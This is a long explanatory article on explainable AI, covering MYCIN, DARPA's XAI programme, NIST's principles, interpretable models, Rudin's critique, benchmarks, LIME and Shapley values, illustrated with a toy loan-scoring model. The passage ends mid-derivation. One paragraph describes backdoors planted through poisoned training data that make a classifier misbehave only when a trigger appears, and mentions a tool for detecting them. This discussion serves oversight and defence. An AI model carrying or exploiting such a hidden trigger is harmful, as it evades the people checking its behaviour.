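# Explainable AI: its goals, its methods, and why explanations are often missing

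## What explainable AI is meant to deliver

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain the outputs or workings of AI systems in terms people can understand. Its products range from statistical models small enough to read on a page to software that probes a large neural network from outside and reports which inputs mattered. AI systems now contribute to decisions about loans, diagnoses and jail sentences, and the people affected usually learn little or nothing about how those systems work. Researchers disagree about why. Some think nobody yet knows how to explain such systems adequately, while others think organisations could explain much more than they do but don't want to bear the cost. To judge either view, we need to know what an explanation is supposed to achieve and for whom.

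### Learned rules and black boxes

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, but in machine learning the developer chooses only the general form of a model, a mathematical function from inputs to an output. A training procedure sets the function's numbers, called parameters, by going through past cases, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and gradually adjusting the parameters until the model's outputs come close to the recorded results. The resulting rule is whatever set of parameters fitted the data. Jessica Newman writes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that developers design the model and its learning environment but typically do not decide the value of any particular parameter or how the model arrives at an answer.

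Anyone can inspect the parameters of a model that has only four. A large neural network has billions, and a single one seldom corresponds to anything people have a word for. Researchers call a system a black box when an observer can see what goes in and what comes out but can't follow the steps in between, because they are too complex or are kept secret. When the problem is complexity, even the developers can't follow them. Secrecy affects only outsiders, so even a very simple formula is a black box to a bank's customers if the bank doesn't disclose it.

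### A refused loan

A toy case makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past loans. The model uses three features, the field's word for inputs: low income (I), high debt (D) and a late payment on record (L). Each is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if it does not. The score is

0.60 − 0.05·I − 0.05·D − 0.20·L − 0.10·I·D

and the bank approves anyone at 0.50 or above. An applicant with a clean file scores 0.60. Low income alone brings the score to 0.55, as does high debt alone, and the bank still lends. Both together bring it to 0.40, because the last term takes off another 0.10 only when income is low and debt is high at once. Statisticians call this an interaction. Our applicant has low income, high debt and a late payment, so the score is 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the bank refuses.

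This model is interpretable, meaning a person can follow how it reaches each output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts such models with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Many post-hoc methods don't need access to the inside of the model, only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation, such as the formula here, covers the model's behaviour as a whole, while a local one, such as the subtraction ending in 0.20, covers a single decision.

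Local explanations come in several forms. An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered one output. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. If the person affected can make that change, researchers call it recourse.

Explanations can be judged on faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model computed, and plausibility, the degree to which they convince the reader. A letter attributing the refusal to "insufficient savings" might convince the applicant completely, but it would be false because savings are not among the model's inputs.

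### From MYCIN to data protection law

The first systems with an explanation facility used rules written by people rather than learned from data. One was MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. It applied if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. Its explanation facility began as a debugging aid, a command Edward Shortliffe had added to display the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team realised at its weekly meetings that showing the same rule in English would give a physician some idea of why the program was asking a question.

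Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe the explanation facility this grew into. When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the current goal (finding the category of the organism), the facts already established, such as its rod shape, and the rule that needed the missing fact. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moved down the chain, to show how a fact had been established. For one laboratory result the reply was "You said so", with the number of the question. The facility worked because the builders composed every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with a template for translating it into English, and because the program kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule that succeeded or failed.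 Making the explanations faithful took little extra effort, since the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that was running.

Expert systems then fell out of favour. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes the years from the early 1990s to the early 2010s as an "Explainability Winter" with little new research. The label fits later systems like MYCIN better than it fits work on neural networks, which had no written rules to print, so researchers tried to extract rules from them. By the mid-1990s there was enough of this work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review it in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). They warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

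One example is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik tested on four data sets in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN generates artificial cases, records how the trained network classifies them, and grows a decision tree (a flow chart of tests) that reproduces those classifications. Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 tests to keep it readable. The trees gave the same answers as their networks on 86 to 96 per cent of the cases held back for testing. For heart disease, the extracted tree classified 81.8 per cent of patients correctly, compared with 84.5 per cent for the network and 71.0 per cent for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. But the extracted tree was still a different model from the network. It gave a different answer for roughly one heart patient in seventeen, and where the two gave the same answer, they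 could have reached it in different ways.

Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, brought the problem back in the 2010s. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives two causes for the revival. Users could not tell how systems reached their decisions, so they might not be able to defend relying on them, and developers often did not understand their own systems. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, planned a programme on the subject in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, state the goal as systems whose models and decisions end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Because the goal is appropriate trust, an explanation that leads an analyst to overrule a bad recommendation has succeeded. Slides from an August 2016 briefing, which DARPA (2025) keeps online, present the aim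 as questions from a user, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

The programme started from the assumption that the most accurate models were the hardest to explain. Eleven teams worked on the machine learning. Some designed models that were more readable from the start, some trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their outputs, and some fitted a simpler model to a black box, much as TREPAN had. A twelfth team was meant to turn the psychology of explanation into a computational model, but this proved too hard, and the team delivered descriptive models instead.

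By July 2021 the starting assumption looked less secure. In the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's manager, reports a technique that compares the evidence behind an image classification with evidence from the model's training. It raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. These gains are modest, but the assumption had ruled out any gain. The user studies, with about 12,700 participants, had more mixed results. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could get in the way. The programme found no method that suited every kind of user, and none has emerged since. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, still describes a field with no agreement on how to achieve explainability.

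The law also creates demand for explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to give people information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Phillips and colleagues list it among the reasons for this demand, along with the much older US Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

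When MYCIN's builders tried to use its rules to teach medical students, they were surprised by how little its explanations helped. Clancey describes this in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, which recounts the construction of the teaching program, GUIDON. One rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could display that rule but couldn't explain that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because nobody had put that information into the system. MYCIN also often raised one possible cause of an illness before another only because of the order in which its builders had entered the rules, so a faithful explanation of why it asked about that cause first would have taught a student nothing about medicine.

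An explanation, as the term is used here, describes how a system reached its output, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the output is right. An output can come with either one alone. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that a justification may serve mainly to persuade the user, and gives the example of a system that advertises the input of the country's best physicians, which reveals nothing about the case in hand. In England in 2020, students got an explanation without a justification when they learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favored rich schools. The algorithm was simple, and Brookings recounts that learning how it worked led students to protest in the streets.

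The subtraction from 0.60 to 0.20 fully explains why the bank refused our loan applicant, but not whether a bank should take off 0.20 for a late payment. Deciding that requires figures on how often people with late payments default, and a view about what it is fair to hold against them.

### Who is asking

Developers mostly want to use explanations to find faults. One image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures, which accuracy scores on similar pictures would never reveal. Developers looking for such faults can use a lot of technical detail. Google's What-If Tool, for instance, has dashboards that show how a model performs in different hypothetical situations. With the loan model, a developer might ask whether the extra 0.10 for low income with high debt reflects a real pattern or a quirk of a few dozen old loans. Brookings cites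 a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most deployments of explainable AI served the organisations' own engineers.

An expert looking at a recommendation on the screen has less time and a narrower problem, which is whether to rely on it. Turek describes a tool for an algorithm that checks chest images for air trapped around the lung. The tool explained the algorithm's verdicts by showing similar images from its training data. Radiologists who used it became better at predicting the algorithm's verdict than at predicting the condition. That is useful to people testing the software, but a doctor at the bedside needs to know when the algorithm is wrong, and being able to predict its verdict does not show that.

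The person the bank has refused wants an even shorter explanation that covers which facts counted, whether they are correct, and what to do next. A dashboard is no use to them, but a statement like "You had a late payment in March" is, especially if it is wrong, because they can then dispute the error.

Even if every such letter were accurate, a regulator could not tell from them whether the bank discriminates. The formula contains neither sex nor ethnicity, but low income may be more common in one group than another, so the regulator needs refusal rates by group, which appear neither in the formula nor in any single decision. Karimi similarly separates questions about the data and the world behind them ("Why are most successful applicants male?") from questions about the model, such as those about its weights, and questions about one decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?"). Karimi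 argues that all of these are questions about cause and effect, and that the field remains divided because it has hardly tried to find the causal models needed to answer them. Karimi concedes that such models are hard to obtain, so for now the thesis is more useful for explaining why the field is divided than for answering the questions.

A safety team overseeing a capable model, such as a large language model, has perhaps the most demanding version of the task, because it is worried about behaviour that has not yet occurred. It needs to know what the model would do under conditions nobody has tried, and explanations of past decisions can't tell it that, however good they are. Turek describes a small-scale case in which an attacker tampers with training data to plant a backdoor, so that an image classifier works normally until a trigger, such as a patch of colour, appears in the picture.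 Explanations of its outputs on ordinary pictures would look fine, because those pictures don't contain the trigger. Researchers in the DARPA programme built an interactive tool for finding possible triggers, and as of September 2020 a person using it did better than the automated detectors did alone.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues tried to state what a good explanation must have whoever receives it. They settled on four principles:

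- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough of its output.

The first principle is deliberately weak, and a refusal letter giving only "reason: credit score" would meet it. The letter about insufficient savings meets the first two principles but fails the third. The formula would be a completely accurate explanation, but it would not be meaningful to many applicants. Explanation accuracy is also distinct from decision accuracy, since a wrong refusal can come with a faithful explanation and a correct approval can come with an invented one.

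Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a photograph of an apple, it should report that it found no bird, and given a blurred bird, it should report that the picture is too poor to name the species. The loan model has a less visible limit. Someone who has never borrowed has no late payment on record, so L is 0. The model therefore treats that person exactly like a borrower who has paid on time for twenty years, and the bank could not tell the two apart from the score.

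The second and third principles are in tension, because making an explanation brief enough for its whole audience to follow means leaving things out. NIST gives the example of the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which justifiably omits the forecasters' reasons because people have to act at once. Phillips and colleagues say that the right balance depends on context and that ways of measuring how well an explanation meets either principle are still being developed, so the principles are hard to enforce as they stand. They also apply the principles only to systems "intended or required to be explainable", without specifying which systems those should be.

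## Models that can be read directly

A model small enough to read, like the bank's loan formula, is its own explanation, so nothing has to be left out. With other kinds of readable model, the reader might look at a table of points, a list of rules, a set of curves or a few named concepts.

### Scorecards, trees and rule lists

A point scorecard assigns whole-number points to facts about a person and compares the total with a cut-off. The bank could replace its formula with a scorecard that gives two points for a late payment, one for low income and one for high debt, and refuse anyone with two or more. The three yes-or-no features give eight possible kinds of applicant, and all eight would get the same decision as before. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces scorecards to a parole model of 1928, which gave people points for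 being a "ne'er do well". Physicians have themselves developed hundreds of medical scorecards.

An algorithm can also learn the points from data. The obvious method is to fit an ordinary statistical model and round its weights, but Rudin reports that this tends to give inaccurate scorecards. An algorithm called RiskSLIM searches the whole numbers directly. For n past cases, it chooses points bⱼ between −10 and 10 that minimise

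(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ · (number of features with non-zero points)

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's value for feature j, and yᵢ is +1 if the predicted event happened and −1 if it did not. The first term grows when the scores favour the wrong outcome, and the second adds a fixed penalty λ for every feature on the card. On one such card for released prisoners, four items add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24. Release at 40 or older subtracts a point. A total of 1 means a 50.0 per cent risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means 95.3 per cent.

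A rule list is simpler to read than a decision tree, since the reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The bank's policy fits in three lines:

- If there is a late payment, refuse.
- Otherwise, if income is low and debt is high, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

The usual way to grow a tree is greedy. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the cases, then the best question for each resulting group, and never goes back to reconsider. Rudin warns that this can produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The alternative is to search for the best whole model, the one that minimises

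(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules or leaves)

When λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try each one, but the CORELS algorithm uses theorems to rule out huge groups of them at once. It found the best list for a data set of Florida criminal records in under a minute.

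Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested this kind of search on 79 classification data sets. Optimal trees were much smaller than greedy ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took roughly a hundred times longer to train. The greedy trees were larger even with a cap of six levels, which Billa and colleagues set because deeper trees would often have had hundreds of nodes, too many for anyone to read.

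### Additive models

Most real features take many values, and a single weight can be too crude for them. The risk of default might fall steeply as income rises from 10,000 to 30,000 and hardly change after that. A generalised additive model (GAM) handles this by giving each feature its own curve:

f(x) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here b is the starting value, xᵢ is the applicant's value for feature i, and fᵢ is the curve for that feature. To read the model, a person looks up each value on its curve and adds the results to b. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) describes how statisticians fit such a model. They build each curve as a weighted sum of simple fixed shapes and choose the weights that best match the data, with a penalty for roughness so that the curve doesn't follow every random bump. A newer type, the explainable boosting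 machine (EBM), builds its curves by adding up many small decision trees, each using only one feature.

The loan formula almost fits this pattern. Its starting value is 0.60, and its "curves" are −0.05·I, −0.05·D and −0.20·L. What doesn't fit is the extra 0.10 for having low income and high debt together, because no curve for income alone or debt alone can express it. The model needs one pairwise term:

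f(x) = b + f₁(I) + f₂(D) + f₃(L) + f₁₂(I, D), where f₁₂(I, D) = −0.10·I·D

A pairwise term appears as a grid instead of a curve. This one has four cells, three containing zero and one containing −0.10. An EBM selects useful pairs automatically, but it normally doesn't go beyond pairs because a three-feature term would need a cube, which few people can read.

Readability is a matter of degree. A model with 37 features has 37 curves, plus a grid for each pair. An analyst can check any one curve or grid but can't keep them all in mind.

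Whether people can read a model also depends on whether they understand its features. A curve for "character" doesn't help applicants who don't know how the bank measures character. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two data sets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telecoms provider and one for predicting who smokes. They took the ten most useful features in each and kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they haven't yet tested whether readers prefer the resulting explanations.

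### Concept bottlenecks

Scorecards, trees and curves all need meaningful input columns, but a photograph has only pixels. A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to predict a short list of named concepts from the raw input, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. If the bank received photographs of paper statements instead of a table, the network would estimate whether each statement showed low income, high debt or a late payment, and the loan formula would compute its result from those estimates.

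This design lets people correct the concepts before the model uses them to make a prediction. If the network mistook a payment made on time for a late one, a loan officer could change L from 1 to 0, and our applicant's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. But somebody has to label the training examples with the concepts as well as the outcomes, which can be expensive, and the step from pixels to concepts remains a black box. The concept scores can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named for. If the network outputs 0.83 for "late payment" instead of a yes, the decimals may reflect something else on the page that happened to predict default.

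Rudin describes a different design for classifying images, which adds a layer of prototypes to a neural network. During training, the network selects parts of the training pictures as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by measuring how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. The user can see which parts the network compared, and this explanation is faithful because those comparisons determine the answer. But it is incomplete, because a deep network computes each similarity and the user can't see why it rated two patches of feathers as alike.

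### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, partly because a separate explanation may not be faithful to the model. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell from it which people are affected. The trees that TREPAN extracted from neural networks had this problem.

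An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can imitate a score that doesn't.

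This reasoning is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true of a black box. For example, the bank could rerun a refused application with one fact changed and report the new result, without anyone understanding the model. Rudin answers that narrow statements don't tell the user enough. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Anyone who could read the model would see the omission.

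The argument also depends on accuracy, because a court might reasonably accept an opaque score that made far fewer mistakes. Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the two are equally accurate on the Broward data, with similar rates of each kind of error.

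The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they had a 1 per cent chance of entering each of 130 answers incorrectly, about 73 per cent of questionnaires would contain at least one error.

The comparison doesn't quite test whether simple models can match complex ones, though it is often cited as evidence that they can. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. It is a black box because the company keeps it secret, which is profitable. The Broward result does show that more than a hundred extra factors added no measurable accuracy beyond age, sex and prior offences. But it comes from one county, and being as accurate as COMPAS does not make either method accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

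A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to a proper test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes even though the organisers had not asked for such a model. Rudin also objects to the chart DARPA used in 2016 to illustrate its assumption that accurate models are harder to explain. The chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it.

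### Why a simple model often exists

It may seem like luck that a three-rule list can do the work of a long questionnaire. Rudin's explanation rests on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

The models whose accuracy on a data set is close to the best achievable are called the Rashomon set. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 borrowed it from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. A data set is finite and noisy, so it isn't enough to determine one correct model. Methods as different as neural networks and forests of decision trees often reach almost the same accuracy on it while disagreeing about individual cases, which suggests that the set is large and varied. Such a set probably includes some functions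 that a simpler function could approximate closely, so it probably includes a simple model as well.

The loan example shows this on a small scale. The original formula, the scorecard and the rule list all make the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant. So does an additive formula without the pairwise term, 0.625 − 0.10·I − 0.10·D − 0.20·L. Each of its scores is off by 0.025, but none crosses the cut-off of 0.50. If the bank cares only about decisions, it cannot use its data to choose between these models.

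Rudin presents the argument as a conjecture ("I suspect this happens often in practice"). It can fail because a large set of models may contain none that a person could read, or because nobody can find the simple model even if it exists. The only way to know whether a particular problem has a usable simple model is to try to find one. A lender that has never fitted a scorecard or an EBM to its own data therefore has no basis for saying that it needs a black box.

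Faithful explanations of two models can therefore give an applicant different reasons for the same decision. Under the rule list, the bank refused our applicant because of the late payment, without considering income or debt. Under the scorecard, low income and high debt supplied half the points.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows the same effect in trained models. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula with four features, trained several black boxes that all had low error, and computed attributions for each. In the true formula, recent credit inquiries moved the score by 37.5 points on average. In the attributions, that figure ranged from 35.6 to 41.8 depending on the model, and the order of the two weakest features also varied. Interpretable models have the same problem. An applicant can learn exactly how the bank's model works,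 but the bank could have chosen an equally good model that would have given a different reason.

### What the benchmarks measure

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 data sets. They trained the models 68,500 times to search for each type's best settings, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means that a gain in one does not always bring a loss in the other, though it may on some data sets.

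Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that had compared GAMs with neural networks on a total of 430 data sets, and neither consistently did better. Networks once had a slight edge on large data sets, but it had faded by about 2015. Most of the networks were tiny by current standards, and one with 150 parameters was big enough for the review's "large" category. For the most common classification score, differences between papers accounted for 97 per cent of the variation that data set size and the other recorded characteristics left unexplained. This may reflect researchers' skill and habits more than the models themselves.

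In September 2026, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues published *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, which used a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. They scored ten models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. An AUROC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The EBM and XGBoost, a widely used black box that adds up hundreds of decision trees, both scored 0.8430. The best model scored 0.8440 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. All ten scores fell within a range of less than 0.005.

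The choice of columns mattered about ten times as much. Earlier studies of this survey had reported scores of about 0.89, partly because they included two facts that usually come after heart trouble, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed these, every model's score fell by about 0.05.

They also used the EBM's readability to study a gap between the sexes. With a single cut-off, the model detected 75.4 per cent of the women's heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of the men's. Deleting sex from the model would not be enough, because the grids showed that sex also acted through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. By editing those terms and adjusting the starting value for each sex, the researchers cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well and need no readable model,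 so the EBM's advantage was that it showed the cause of the gap.

These results do not settle the matter for tables, because developers have since built a new kind of black box, a neural network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. The user gives the network the old loans and the new application together, and it predicts the outcome in one pass without further training. It is especially opaque because it never produces a formula for the bank's own data that anyone could inspect. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some recognisable intermediate steps inside one of these networks, but describes understanding of how they compute as very limited.

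TabArena, a public benchmark, shows how quickly they have advanced. In its first standings, which *TabArena* (2025) reported in June 2025, the leader was a neural network trained afresh for each data set, with tree-based methods close behind. By September 2026 the whole top ten consisted of pretrained models and elaborate automated systems, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the full standings of 99 methods at the end of October 2026, from which these four are taken:

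| Method | Readable? | Elo, 38 classification data sets | Gap to best | Elo, 13 regression data sets | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | No | 1,929 | 4% | 2,269 | 1% |
| XGBoost (tuned) | No | 1,340 | 20% | 1,422 | 11% |
| EBM (tuned) | Yes | 1,268 | 23% | 1,105 | 17% |
| Linear model (tuned) | Yes | 1,027 | 33% | 397 | 39% |

Classification means predicting a category, and regression means predicting a quantity, such as a price. Elo is a rating borrowed from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten contests out of eleven. The rating reflects how often one method beats another but not by how much. The "gap to best" columns give the average amount by which the best method's error on each data set was lower than the error of the method in that row.

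On classification, the EBM is only slightly behind XGBoost, which fits the earlier studies. The pretrained models are well ahead of all the others, readable or not. A 23 per cent cut in error would raise an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.92. This figure slightly overstates the competing models' advantage, because it assumes that the user could pick the best model for each data set in advance. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for pretrained table models, puts the advantage of these models over tree-based methods such as XGBoost at two to four percentage points of accuracy. On regression, the EBM does worse, and the plain linear model does very badly.

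Pretrained models likely gained nothing on the heart survey partly because Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two older ones, both of which now rank far below the leaders. The amount of data may also have mattered. Their models learned from about 265,000 people, while most TabArena data sets have fewer than 10,000 rows, and pretraining should help most when there is little other data to learn from. Nobody has yet published a test of the current leaders on the heart survey, so it isn't clear how much each reason contributes.

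On tables with meaningful columns, the accuracy lost by using a readable model has grown from roughly nothing to a small but real amount, which varies from one data set to the next. A readable model can still be the better choice. Rudin recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Much bigger gains came from reading the models, spotting mistakes in the data and fixing them. Benchmarks don't measure such gains because they hold the data fixed. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model would lose in that case.

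### Images and open-ended language

Data that doesn't come in tables, such as images, is very different. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and none of them means anything alone, since the same pixel may show a wing in one picture and sky in the next. A short rule about pixels would be useless even if it were easy to read. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains here, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the network itself. So far, prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were made from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, goes further, saying that many such designs, including concept bottlenecks, add a lot of interpretability without losing accuracy.

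Those claims may be true, but they use "interpretable" in a looser sense than the one that applies to a scorecard. A person can work out a scorecard's answer by hand from the facts, but not a prototype network's, because its similarity scores are computed with millions of parameters. Only the last step of such a model is readable. For images, no fully readable model comes close to the accuracy of a deep network.

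Open-ended language is even harder. A large language model selects each word from tens of thousands of candidates based on all the text before it, and its users may ask about anything. A concept bottleneck would need a list of every concept that could matter to any question, and no such list exists. MYCIN's hand-written templates could cover bacterial infections, but nobody could write enough of them for general conversation. No readable model can do what a language model does, so choosing one means giving up open-ended conversation.

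### Can explaining raise accuracy?

Li makes the boldest recent claim about the trade-off, that requiring a system to explain itself can make it more accurate. Li's system, RashomonLLM, has three language-model agents. The first writes plain-English explanations of how the features relate to the outcome, including conditions that a single number can't express, such as when a feature matters only for certain customers. The second makes predictions with the help of these explanations. The third examines the errors and revises the instructions, and the cycle repeats until the errors stop falling.

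Li tested the system on three tasks: predicting which customers would leave a company, how long patients would survive, and which live streams users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would click on. The system was more accurate than both standard prediction models and existing explanation methods. Li also removed or altered parts of it to find the source of the gain, which Li attributes to the quality of the explanations. The DARPA programme reported modest accuracy gains for image classifiers, which gives the general idea some independent support.

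But Li uses "faithful" in an unusual sense, to mean that an explanation matches the true relationships in the data, whatever the model computed. A written hypothesis such as "new customers leave when their bill goes up" can improve predictions if it is correct. That doesn't show that the agent making the prediction used the hypothesis in the way the text suggests, and the agent is itself a large language model whose workings nobody can read. Li's result is evidence that accurate statements about the world help a model predict. Someone refused a loan by such a system would still not know whether the explanation described how the decision was made.

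## Scoring the inputs behind a decision

An attribution can score the features behind a model's decision even when nobody can read the model itself. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues call attribution the predominant approach in the field in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). An organisation can use attribution without losing accuracy, but the scores depend on choices that most readers never see.

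### LIME: a small model around one case

A model may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave almost like a simple weighted sum for cases close to a given one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, looks for that weighted sum in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of facts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or the patches of a photograph.
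2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of those facts removed.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

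Here f is the black box, x is the original case, z is an altered copy and D is the distance between x and z. The penalty Ω keeps g small. The width σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance from the original.

The refused loan applicant has three facts, so LIME can use all eight possible copies instead of sampling. Suppose each changed fact divides a copy's weight by four. The best linear fit is then 0.664 − 0.13·I − 0.13·D − 0.20·L, which gives the applicant 0.204, close to the true 0.20. If all eight copies count equally, the fit becomes 0.625 − 0.10·I − 0.10·D − 0.20·L. The score for low income has moved from −0.13 to −0.10 although the bank's model is the same, and the method doesn't determine which width is right. With a realistic number of features, LIME also has to sample at random, so a second run can produce different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*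 (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which inputs mattered. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. LIME highlighted the snow, and after seeing its explanations, 25 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, up from 12 before.

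"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. And if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it. LIME can measure how well its weighted sum matches the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, and a user can ask to see that figure.

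### Shapley values and SHAP

The other leading method compares our applicant, who scored 0.20, with an applicant who has a clean file (I = D = L = 0) and scores 0.60. It then divides the difference of −0.40 among the three facts using the Shapley value, a rule game theorists devised for sharing a team's winnings among members whose usefulness depends on who else is playing.

To apply it, we start from the clean file and switch in the applicant's facts one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The late payment lowers the score by 0.20 wherever it comes in the order. Low income lowers the score by 0.05 if it comes before high debt and by 0.15 if it comes after, because having both takes off an extra 0.10. Three facts can come in six orders, and income precedes debt in three of them, so the average for income is −0.10. By the same reasoning, debt gets −0.10. The late payment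 gets −0.20, and the three scores add up to −0.40.

The general formula for feature i out of n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are switched in. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For low income, the sets are the empty set, {L}, {D} and {D, L}, and the sum is ⅓·(−0.05) + ⅙·(−0.05) + ⅙·(−0.15) + ⅓·(−0.15) = −0.10.

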